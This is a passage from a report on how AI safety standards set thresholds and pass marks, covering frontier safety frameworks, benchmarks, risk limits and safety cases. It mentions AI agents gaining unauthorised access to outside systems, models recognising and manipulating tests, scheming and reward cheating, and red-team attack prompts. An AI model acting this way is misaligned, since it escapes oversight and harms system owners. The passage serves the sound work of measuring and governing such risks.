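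Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard that judgement can be. A company reaches it when AI can replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or when AI plausibly helps to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic changed the policy's wording on this in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledged in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

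*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened next. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 9 November, Anthropic published its view that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it declared in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The declaration is compatible with the earlier statement because it concerns a trend rather than a single model, but Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check it. Waiting for complete data, however, would mean deciding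 after the faster research had already happened.

Intermediate levels can provide earlier warning. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, reports that Google added "tracked" tiers below its critical levels for weapons and misalignment. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) assesses that model against both kinds of level. OpenAI had some warning with its Astra model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its main framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that further tests had put the model at that level. A company that rewrites its rules as a model reaches their thresholds may be applying what it learned from the model or loosening the rules to accommodate it, and only a comparison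 of the old and new texts can show which.

### Kasirzadeh's six measurement problems

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh published an early critique of these frameworks, *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024). It treats the first version of Anthropic's policy as an attempt to measure a construct, catastrophic risk, through proxies that include capability tests and attempts to misuse the model. The result is a grade called an AI Safety Level. Kasirzadeh identified six problems with this approach. The policy has since changed enough to compare the first version with version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

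| Problem in 2024 | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Several models that are safe alone could cause a catastrophe together. | Partly answered. Anthropic now assesses the overall risk from all its public models, but its thresholds include no test of models acting together. |
| The policy counted only catastrophes "directly caused" by AI, although AI could also contribute indirectly. | Partly answered. One threshold now concerns sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, but there is no method for measuring such contributions. |
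| The highest safety levels had no definition. | Replaced. Anthropic no longer sets future levels with lists of controls, and asks for strong arguments instead. |
| Nobody justified the figures for deaths and damage that define a catastrophe. | Unanswered. Anthropic removed its figures. OpenAI uses 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, close to SB 53's definition, and gives no reason for those numbers. |
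| Attempts to misuse a model cannot show that it is safe. | Partly answered. Anthropic now combines them with other evidence, but warns that models may increasingly detect and manipulate tests. |
| Developers were not accountable for placing a model at too low a level. | Partly answered. Outside reviewers now publish disagreements, as METR did, but the policy attaches no penalty to a wrong classification. |

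The third answer shifted the difficulty to judging risk assessments. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good one, and it wants third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. A company can't really solve the fourth problem, because how many deaths make a catastrophe is a political question.

### A cheap filter followed by a better test

Training compute is known early, before capability test results are available, but it is a weak indicator of danger and the tests are a better one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends using compute to select models for closer examination, but not to directly determine high-stakes decisions such as whether a company may release a model.

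The threshold for testing should be low, because testing a harmless model costs the developer only one round of tests, while a dangerous model that falls below the threshold would go untested. The EU's AI Act allows errors in both directions to be corrected. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold that does.

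The EU and California leave most of the definition of the capability test to developers. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must set measurable levels based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds. This approach lets the rules cover new dangers as they emerge, but two developers can set different thresholds for the same danger, as the weapons texts do. A standard for a single, well-defined harm can set one test for all developers.

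The developer with a million tasks a month shows why the filter has to suit the harm. Suppose its agents run on a distilled model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and its revenue is $80 million. A standard that copied the compute figure from either Brussels or California would miss it. The writer therefore chooses a filter that the developer can answer from its settings and invoices:

- Can the agents connect to systems that the developer does not operate?
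- Do they perform more than 10,000 tasks a month, counting those of affiliated companies?

If one task in every 10,000 leads to a breach, a company just above that limit would cause about one breach a month. Affiliates count so that no company can avoid the standard by splitting its business. This developer answers yes to both questions and goes on to the capability test.

In that test, outside testers give the agents the best tools and instructions they can devise and order them to break into 300 different decoy systems. If every attempt fails, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the agents' success rate on similar systems is below about 1 per cent. The developer then only has to log connections, report intrusions, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its tools. If even one attempt succeeds, the developer must meet the whole standard.

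The developer's agents get into 41 of the 300 systems, so the standard covers the developer. The agents did not break in during any of the 3,000 staged tasks, but that does not exempt the developer, because nobody had told them to break in during those tasks.

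## Setting the pass mark

The developer must now meet the whole standard, but the standard doesn't yet limit the total number of breaches. Even a requirement that 99.9 per cent of tasks be free of unauthorised access would allow 1,000 breaches in a month of a million tasks.

| Tasks that must be free of breaches | Breaches allowed per million tasks |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 100,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 |
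| 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 1 |

A limit of one breach a month allows one breach in a million tasks, a pass mark of 99.9999 per cent. Few readers will see at a glance that this is a thousand times stricter than 99.9 per cent, so the committee should write the limit as a number of breaches.

The pass mark also has to be either a rate or a total. If a developer grows to ten million tasks a month, a limit of one breach per million tasks allows it ten breaches a month, while a limit of one breach a month still allows only one. Using a rate treats large and small developers alike, but only a total caps the harm that one company does to outsiders. Even then, fifty companies that each cause one breach a month would cause fifty in all.

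The committee cannot determine the pass mark by measurement, because it depends on how much harm people are willing to accept. Other writers of standards and benchmarks have had to choose one anyway. Some fix a percentage or compare each system with existing ones. Others work backwards from a tolerable amount of harm or add a safety margin to their best guess.

### China's 90 per cent

China set a percentage as the pass mark in its national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 kinds of risky content, including incitement to subvert the state, age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must contain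 none of them.

An appendix, which is for reference only, describes how to test this and how to test whether the model refuses the right questions:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks, graded by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of risky content |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks, graded by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of risky content |
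| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last check is there because a model that refused everything would pass the other three. The questions a general-purpose model should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

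A fixed percentage is practical because developers know it in advance, inspectors only need to count, and nobody has to estimate how much harm a bad answer does. But the clause that sets the pass mark at 90 per cent contains no reason for choosing that figure over 85 or 95.

The sample creates a further difficulty. Suppose that exactly 90 per cent of all the answers a model would give are free of risky content. A sample of 1,000 answers will then contain about 100 risky ones, give or take the luck of the draw. The standard deviation, the usual measure of that luck, is:

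√(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 9.5

The model passes if the sample contains 100 risky answers or fewer, which happens about 53 per cent of the time. If the developer may draw a new sample after each failure, the model has an 89 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Requiring a pass from both the human and the software graders makes the test harder. If the two results were independent, the model would pass both about 28 per cent of the time.

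The committee could raise the required score so that a borderline model rarely passes by luck. If at least 916 of the 1,000 answers had to be free of risky content, a model with a true rate of 90 per cent would pass less than 5 per cent of the time. But a model with a true rate of 91.6 per cent, above the required 90 per cent, would then fail about half the time. A larger sample reduces both errors. A standard should therefore specify the target true rate, the score a sample must reach and the number of retests allowed.

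An overall percentage can also hide a complete failure on one kind of risk. Under the appendix, the question bank should have at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. In a bank of the minimum size, a model could disclose a trade secret in answer to all 20 questions on that subject and lose only one percentage point. A separate minimum score for each risk would prevent this, but with only 20 questions the result would depend heavily on luck.

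### Grading on a curve

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, avoids most of the arbitrariness of a fixed percentage by comparing systems with one another. *AILuminate* (2025) describes version 1.0 of its safety benchmark, which counts the share of a system's answers that violate a set of rules. It then divides that share by the share for a reference system:

relative score = system's violation rate / reference system's violation rate

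| Grade | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers violate the rules |
| Very Good | Relative score of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Relative score between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Relative score from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | Relative score of 3 or more |

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, which outsiders can download, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. At least two such systems will therefore always earn Good or better, so no developer can object that the grade is technically impossible to achieve.

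The comparison also becomes stricter as the reference systems improve. If the reference has a violation rate of 2 per cent, a system with a rate of 2.5 per cent is Good. If the reference's rate later falls to 1 per cent, the same system drops to Fair. This suits a buyer choosing between products, but it is awkward in a legal standard because a developer could fall out of compliance without changing its system.

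A comparison can't show whether the best existing systems are safe enough. If the reference agents caused 400 breaches per million tasks, agents that caused 590 would still be graded Good. MLCommons partly deals with this by giving its top grade an absolute limit, which it set beyond what any system it had tested could reach. That limit is also a fixed percentage, the same 99.9 per cent that seemed strict for the developer's agents.

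The software that grades the answers adds to the uncertainty. MLCommons designed it to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless answers. *AILuminate* argues that the comparison largely corrects for this, because the same software also grades the reference system. But false alarms can bring two systems' scores closer together. Suppose the reference violates the rules in 1 per cent of its answers and another system in 3 per cent, and the software also flags 2 per cent of harmless answers. The measured rates are then about 3.0 and 4.9 per cent. The second system's relative score falls from 3 to about 1.7, which changes its grade from Poor to Fair. MLCommons warns that the margin of error around a result may span several grades.

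A grade also applies only to the kinds of user the test represents. The benchmark leaves out expert attackers, who would cause many more violations by adapting their prompts to the system. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its attack prompts from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds of improvement. Whoever sets a pass mark therefore needs to specify whether it covers ordinary use or deliberate attack.

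Relative comparisons of risk can also mislead. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks, so they want companies to express any added risk in absolute terms. They also warn that if the baseline includes models competitors are expected to release, each company could justify being reckless by predicting that its competitors will be.

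### Working backwards from tolerable harm

Koessler and her co-authors would rather start from the harm. They propose risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. The next step is to build a risk model, a description of the ways an AI system could lead to that harm. The company uses this model to work out the capability level at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards.

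The committee can do something similar for breaches:

1. A public body decides that outsiders should suffer no more than one serious intrusion from this developer every ten years. "Serious" means that it exposes personal records or interrupts an essential service.
2. Security experts estimate that one breach in 120 is serious.
3. The developer may therefore cause 120 breaches in ten years, which is one a month, or one in a million tasks.

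The method separates a political judgement about how much harm is tolerable from a factual one about how often a breach is serious. A hospital manager can dispute the first without knowing anything about AI agents, and a security researcher can dispute the second without taking a view on the first. If one breach in 12 turns out to be serious, the limit tightens to one breach every ten months.

Regulators of other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. The US aerospace industry had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). It later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, keeping the permitted total about the same. The committee can likewise set one limit for all three ways agents gain unauthorised access, and let the developer decide how to divide its effort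 among them.

Copying a risk limit from another industry is of limited help because the limits can vary widely. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, many regulators use a risk of one death in a million per year for an individual. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, however, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. A committee's limit could therefore differ by a factor of 100,000 depending on which of these figures it copied.

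A tolerable level of risk is also of little use to engineers until someone turns it into things they can measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking exercises. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold.

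In a fictional example, a model solves 60 per cent of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The company must then secure the model to a specified level to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent. Any two of the tolerable risk, the risk indicator (here, the Cybench score) and the control indicator (the level of security) determine the third.

For example, if 1 per cent of tasks expose a password, the developer's agents encounter 10,000 exposed passwords a month. Suppose for now that the whole limit of one breach a month is allotted to breaches through these passwords.

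| How often agents try to misuse an exposed password | Attempts a month | Share of attempts the controls must block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 time in 10 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 time in 20 | 500 | 99.8% |
| 1 time in 100 | 100 | 99% |

If the controls can block only 99 per cent of attempts, the developer has to retrain its agents until they misuse no more than one exposed password in 100. Campos and colleagues would have a company stop development if it can't achieve the control its risk indicator requires.

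An auditor can check whether a company has paired its risk thresholds with control thresholds even before anyone agrees on what the numbers should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives criteria for grading this. They include whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, and whether every threshold for a risk indicator has a matching threshold for controls, stated in words and preferably also in numbers.

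The main weakness of this method is the estimate in the middle, here one serious breach in 120. It has a large effect on the limit, and for rarer harms there may be no incidents to base such an estimate on. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking capabilities to quantities of risk remains difficult. A company that must stay under a limit also has a reason to estimate low. Koessler and her co-authors suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of a scenario. For a biological attack, one assessor could estimate how much AI helps with acquiring a pathogen, and another how much it helps with releasing it.

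Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and her co-authors don't think companies should base decisions on risk thresholds alone yet. They would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and have companies rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Even so, setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. It can also let a company measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, and see which deserves more of its safety budget.

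A Chinese industry standard, YD/T 7173-2026, shows how hard it is to manage without such a unit. It covers companies that develop or use AI and was due to take effect on 1 November 2026. *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (Song, 2026) reports that companies must grade each risk as severe, high, medium or low. The standard also classifies unacceptable risks as major, moderate or general.

Song gives a small loss of property or reputation for an organisation as an example of a low risk. A severe risk could halt the organisation's key business, leak its key data, cause heavy property damage or destroy its reputation. These grades separate minor harms from serious ones, whereas China's 90 per cent pass mark gives every risky answer the same weight.

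But the grades can't be added up. The examples don't establish whether fifty low risks are worse than one severe risk, or how large a property loss equals a data leak. A loss that is minor for a bank could also close a small shop. The developer could use the grades to decide which weaknesses to fix first, but it would still need a limit on how many breaches are permitted.

### Adding a safety margin

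Engineers who don't trust an estimate often leave room for it to be wrong. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes this a rule for companies that sign it. The Code is a voluntary way for providers to comply with the AI Act, and its rules on large-scale harm are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and must explain why they are adequate. When it applies them, it must include a safety margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

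- the source of the risk, for example because a model may become more capable after the company assesses it
- the assessment itself, for example because testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, or because similar assessments have been wrong before
- the safeguards, which someone may get round or switch off

If the risk is unacceptable even with safeguards in place, the company must not proceed. It may have to restrict the model, keep it off the market or recall it, and then assess the risk again. If the company considers the risk acceptable, it must tell the EU's AI Office why, how large a margin it used, and what foreseeable changes would invalidate its reasoning.

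The Code does not say how large the margin should be. The developer could build one from the same three parts. Suppose it expects new tools to double the breach rate before the next assessment. Its earlier estimates were too low by up to a factor of three, and failures of its safeguards could add another half to the rate. Multiplying these gives:

2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9

To stay within one breach a month, the developer should then have a best estimate of no more than one every nine months. This margin is still needed when a staged test gives an upper bound, because that bound only accounts for chance variation in the sample.

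When each uncertainty has its own factor, an auditor can question each one. The auditor might ask for the earlier estimates and find that one was too low by a factor of ten. If the developer announces only a margin of nine, the auditor has nothing to check. But multiplying the factors can be too cautious, because it assumes everything goes wrong at once.

A margin can't replace the other methods, because it has to be set below some limit. The Code leaves that limit to the companies, so a company could set a wide margin below a very lax limit and still have a weak pass mark.

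### Who should decide

Both groups of researchers who propose working backwards from harm want public authorities to decide how much risk is tolerable. Campos and colleagues point out that in aviation the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. They think AI regulators should do the same through a democratic process. Until regulators do, they want companies to write down the risk they accept and consult the public about it.

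The strongest reason for this is that the developer earns money from every task, while the owners of outside systems suffer the breaches. Those owners never agreed to the risk, and most have no contract that lets them demand a lower one.

Governments lack some of the information they need to choose a sensible number, and an AI company could object on those grounds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about attackers and about weaknesses in society's defences. This is a reason for the two to share information when they estimate risks, but it doesn't give the company a better claim to decide how many intrusions a hospital should put up with.

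If a government does not set a pass mark, the companies set their own. When a standard states a number, the people at risk can at least object to it.

Regulators that can't agree on a single risk limit can set two, as British nuclear regulation does. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below the lower one is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics call this rule vague and say it can hold back innovation, but it gives an operator that is already below the upper limit a reason to keep improving.

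Regulators can also vary a limit depending on who would be harmed. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A standard for AI agents could similarly allow fewer breaches of hospital systems than of online shops.

The committee limits the developer to one breach in a million tasks, a figure it worked out from serious intrusions. It also requires the developer to leave a margin below this limit and to justify each part of that margin. The public body will reconsider the limit if more than one in 120 breaches turns out to be serious.

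The developer can't yet show that it complies with this limit. That would take about 3 million clean test tasks, and it has only 3,000, so it needs many more or some other kind of evidence.

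## Writing a safety case when no single number will do

Besides its 3,000 clean test tasks, the developer has a gateway that blocks unlisted addresses, logs of what the gateway blocked, and reports from people who tried to make the agents misuse their access. None of these proves that the agents cause at most one breach in a million tasks, but together they might. One way to combine them is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

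### Claim, argument, evidence and doubts

A safety case for a lift might start from the claim that the cabin will not fall. The argument is that the cabin can fall only if the cables snap and the emergency brake fails. The evidence is load tests on the cables and drop tests on the brake. A careful author also states doubts, for example that the laboratory tested new cables while those in the building are ten years old.

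Without the argument, even a large set of test results doesn't show why good results mean that nobody will get hurt. Large safety cases have many layers of claims, so engineers often draw them as diagrams. In one popular method, Goal Structuring Notation, the overall goal is at the top, smaller goals branch out below it, and every branch ends in a reference to data. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

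Whoever writes the safety case also has to decide what it covers. As Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, engineers draw a boundary around what they treat as the system, usually the parts the designer controls. Some risks go unaddressed if the boundary is too narrow, and the designer has to answer for things nobody on the team can influence if it is too wide. Engineers also state the conditions of use, such as certain roads in dry weather for a driverless car. Long doubts that these methods transfer easily to highly capable AI.

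Some risk always remains, which engineers call residual risk. Feakins and her co-authors cite a training method that OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The method cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Someone at the developer then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

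A standard can require a safety case without naming a metric. It can tell the developer to:

- make a claim specific enough that evidence could show it to be false
- explain why the evidence supports the claim
- trace every branch of the argument to data
- list the doubts, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk
- state what would make the company withdraw the case

An auditor can check each part of a safety case. The case will still contain metrics, but the developer chooses them and has to defend the choice. Two developers may choose different metrics, which makes their results hard to compare. The standard also needs a pass mark set outside the safety case, because otherwise a developer could pass by proving a very modest claim.

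### From British reactors to driverless cars

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Regulations in 1992 then required safety cases for offshore installations. The armed forces followed in 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. Under this kind of regulation, the government sets a goal and each operator has to show how it meets the goal.

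The American standard UL 4600 applies the idea to vehicles without a human driver. Underwriters Laboratories, a standards organisation, published it in April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* notes that the standard's 281 pages concern the quality of the safety argument and do not prescribe technology or tests. "We're not standardizing the product," said Phil Koopman, an engineer who worked on the standard.

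UL confirms that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Instead, it gives long lists of prompts, topics for the company to consider in its argument. GlobalSpec reproduces a clause calling the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case. Design teams are expected to add their own items.

UL 4600 also covers safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose a company claims that its car detects pedestrians within half a second. The company would count how often the car takes longer on real roads, and too many slow detections would show that the claim is wrong. The Robot Report lists these indicators and independent assessment among the standard's contents, and adds that conforming to the standard does not guarantee safety.

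A company could therefore follow UL 4600 and argue for a level of safety that the public would reject. A bill in the US Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would set a minimum for driverless trucks. According to UL Standards & Engagement, which promotes UL 4600 as a tool for complying with the bill, manufacturers would need a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as one without the automation.

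### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. At about the same time, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI paused training its newest models after further reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

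The fullest account of the procedure comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The training team writes the case. It explains how the team keeps training from producing misaligned behaviour, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the model in real time.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
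3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company puts into action a plan to pause all the affected runs.

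For the technical part of the case, staff use AI agents to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, and they track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. They keep tamper-proof records of what the agents did. OpenAI also wants to be able to trace everything it used a misaligned model for, such as generating data or grading other models, so that it can undo the effects. The leaders responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

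These guidelines partly meet a criticism Feakins and her co-authors made in March, that AI safety cases mostly addressed whether a finished model was safe to release. In aerospace, they argue, a system is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. A case that must be complete before training continues can at least change how the company trains the model.

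OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An aircraft engineer can predict much of a new wing's behaviour from physics and earlier wings, but an AI company can't be sure that evidence about its last model applies to a more capable one, which may develop an unexpected ability halfway through the run. Steps 4 and 5 suit that uncertainty because they prepare for the case being wrong. None of the five steps determines how much risk is acceptable, so the leaders have to decide that for each run.

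### What reviewers found weak

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out a template for the UK's AI Security Institute. It uses an inability argument, in which the developer argues that its system is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm, in this case through cyberattacks. Feakins and her co-authors found that the template gives evidence for the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" but no argument linking the two. That argument is the step that most needs defending, because a model can fail a set of hacking exercises and still be dangerous.

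Anthropic has published arguments about its own models together with reviews of those arguments. In 2025 it released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, with reviews by an internal team and the evaluator METR. In comments published alongside the report, the team that wrote it largely agreed with both reviews and saw many ways to improve the report and their safeguards. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, which let it check passages that the public could not see.

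In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic argument, about the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating AI research. In its updated review (2026), METR criticised the argument's reliance on a survey, because earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In a METR trial published in 2025, for instance, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

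METR also found that the argument overlooked a path to harm in which AI greatly speeds up research before it can fully automate the work. A better survey would not fix this gap. One practical advantage of making developers write the argument down is that a reviewer can find such gaps by reading it, before anyone collects more data.

### When the agent tries and the barrier fails

The developer's safety team argues that a breach takes two events. An agent has to attempt unauthorised access, and the barrier, meaning all the controls that should stop it, has to fail. This gives a formula:

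breaches = tasks × share of tasks with an attempt × share of attempts that the barrier fails to stop

Suppose that agents attempt access once in 1,000 tasks and that the barrier fails once in 1,000 tasks. If the two are independent, a month of a million tasks brings 1,000 attempts, and one gets through:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

Independence here means that the barrier is no more likely to fail when an agent tries something than at any other time. If it instead fails in a tenth of the very tasks in which an agent tries, the result is 100 breaches:

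1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 100

The barrier can have the same overall failure rate in both cases, so a report that it works 99.9 per cent of the time would be true in either. At one failure per 1,000 tasks, it fails in 1,000 tasks a month. If those failures are spread at random, about one coincides with an attempt. In the bad case, 100 do, and the other 900 do no harm.

Safeguards tend to fail together when the same thing can cause each of them to fail. In the lift, damp could corrode both the cables and the brake. An unusual task could lead an AI agent to improvise and also put the barrier in conditions its designers didn't test. The team therefore needs evidence of how the barrier performs during attempts, rather than its average performance over all tasks.

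Splitting the claim in two also greatly reduces the number of trials needed to test it. No agent entered a decoy in the 3,000 staged tasks, so by the rule of three the agents make at most one attempt in 1,000 tasks. If the team stages 3,000 attempts and the barrier stops them all, the same rule implies that the barrier fails in at most one attempt in 1,000. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most one breach in a million tasks, from 6,000 trials instead of 3 million. Each bound has 95 per cent confidence, so the team can be at least 90 per cent confident in both.

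To add the ninefold safety margin the developer needs, the team stages 27,000 attempts. The barrier stops every one, which lowers the limit to one breach in nine million tasks. This limit holds only if the staged attempts resemble those agents would make in real work. If they don't, the true number of breaches could still be 100 a month.

### The Nimrod inquiry

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. According to *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the government's inquiry (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

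The inquiry found that the work suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Charles Haddon-Cave pointed out in a later speech, Judiciary of England and Wales' *PIPER 25” OIL & GAS UK CONFERENCE*, that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. BAE Systems left many hazards marked "Open" or "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation of further work. According to the inquiry's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company deliberately did not disclose the scale of these gaps at handover meetings in 2004. The project team and QinetiQ came away with a false sense of security.

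Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety", a large amount of paper describing the aircraft as safe "when manifestly it was not". Critics of safety cases think the danger is built into the method, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins et al. discuss, thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

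Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies were under pressure to continue, so they would probably approve dangerous models. This objection is strongest against broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a catastrophe. The developer's claim is narrower, and other people can count the attempts and breaches that would disprove it.

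Evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is also thin. Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, wrote that some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* challenged that statement. Comparing industries could not settle the matter, because offshore drilling is more dangerous than most work with or without a safety case. According to *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, it is still an open question which research methods could show whether safety cases work.

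### Making the case easier to overturn

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house. Feakins and her co-authors report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. OpenAI's dissent report has a similar purpose, but someone other than the author has to find the problems.

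An independent adviser did not prevent the Nimrod disaster, so a standard has to do more than require an adviser. The challenger needs the full list of hazards, including those the author has not resolved, and must be able to criticise the case without fear of dismissal. In October 2026, less than two weeks after publishing its guidelines, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had helped to lead its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The Associated Press reported OpenAI's position that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and were not fired for speaking out. A standard could protect challengers by requiring the company to send every dissent report, unedited, to its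 board and its auditor.

Recording doubts is not enough either, since BAE Systems had marked its hazards as open. Each doubt needs a person responsible for it and an observation that would reopen the case. The developer's safety team writes:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | What reopens the case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents attempt access in at most one task in 1,000 | No entries in 3,000 staged tasks | Some agents may have recognised the test, and reviewers missed 6 of 40 staged cases | More than 1,000 attempts in a month |
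| The barrier fails in at most one attempt in 9,000 | It stopped all 27,000 staged attempts | Real attempts may differ from staged ones | Any failure when the team repeats the test |
| Agents cause at most one breach in nine million tasks | The two claims above | The list of ways in may be incomplete | Two breaches in one month |

If the last claim is true, two breaches will occur in the same month less than 1 per cent of the time, so if that happened the team would have good reason to stop believing the claim. A new model or tool also reopens the case. While the case is open, the affected agents lose their access to outside systems.

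The table covers only unlisted addresses and misused passwords. The team has no testable barrier to stop agents from misusing systems they are allowed to reach, and its reviewers miss most such cases. It therefore records this hazard as open, names the manager responsible and sets a date for a solution. The limit of one breach in a million tasks applies to all three kinds of breach combined, so the safety case does not yet show that the developer complies.

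## Counting incidents

The safety case does not resolve one hazard, the misuse of permitted systems. Customers already use the agents for a million tasks a month, and something can go wrong in any of them. A standard can require the developer to count these incidents long before anyone agrees on a test.

To turn the count into a metric, the developer has to:

1. Define the events it must report.
2. Grade the severity of each one.
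3. Record the exposure, meaning the amount of use, such as tasks or hours, in which the events could have happened.
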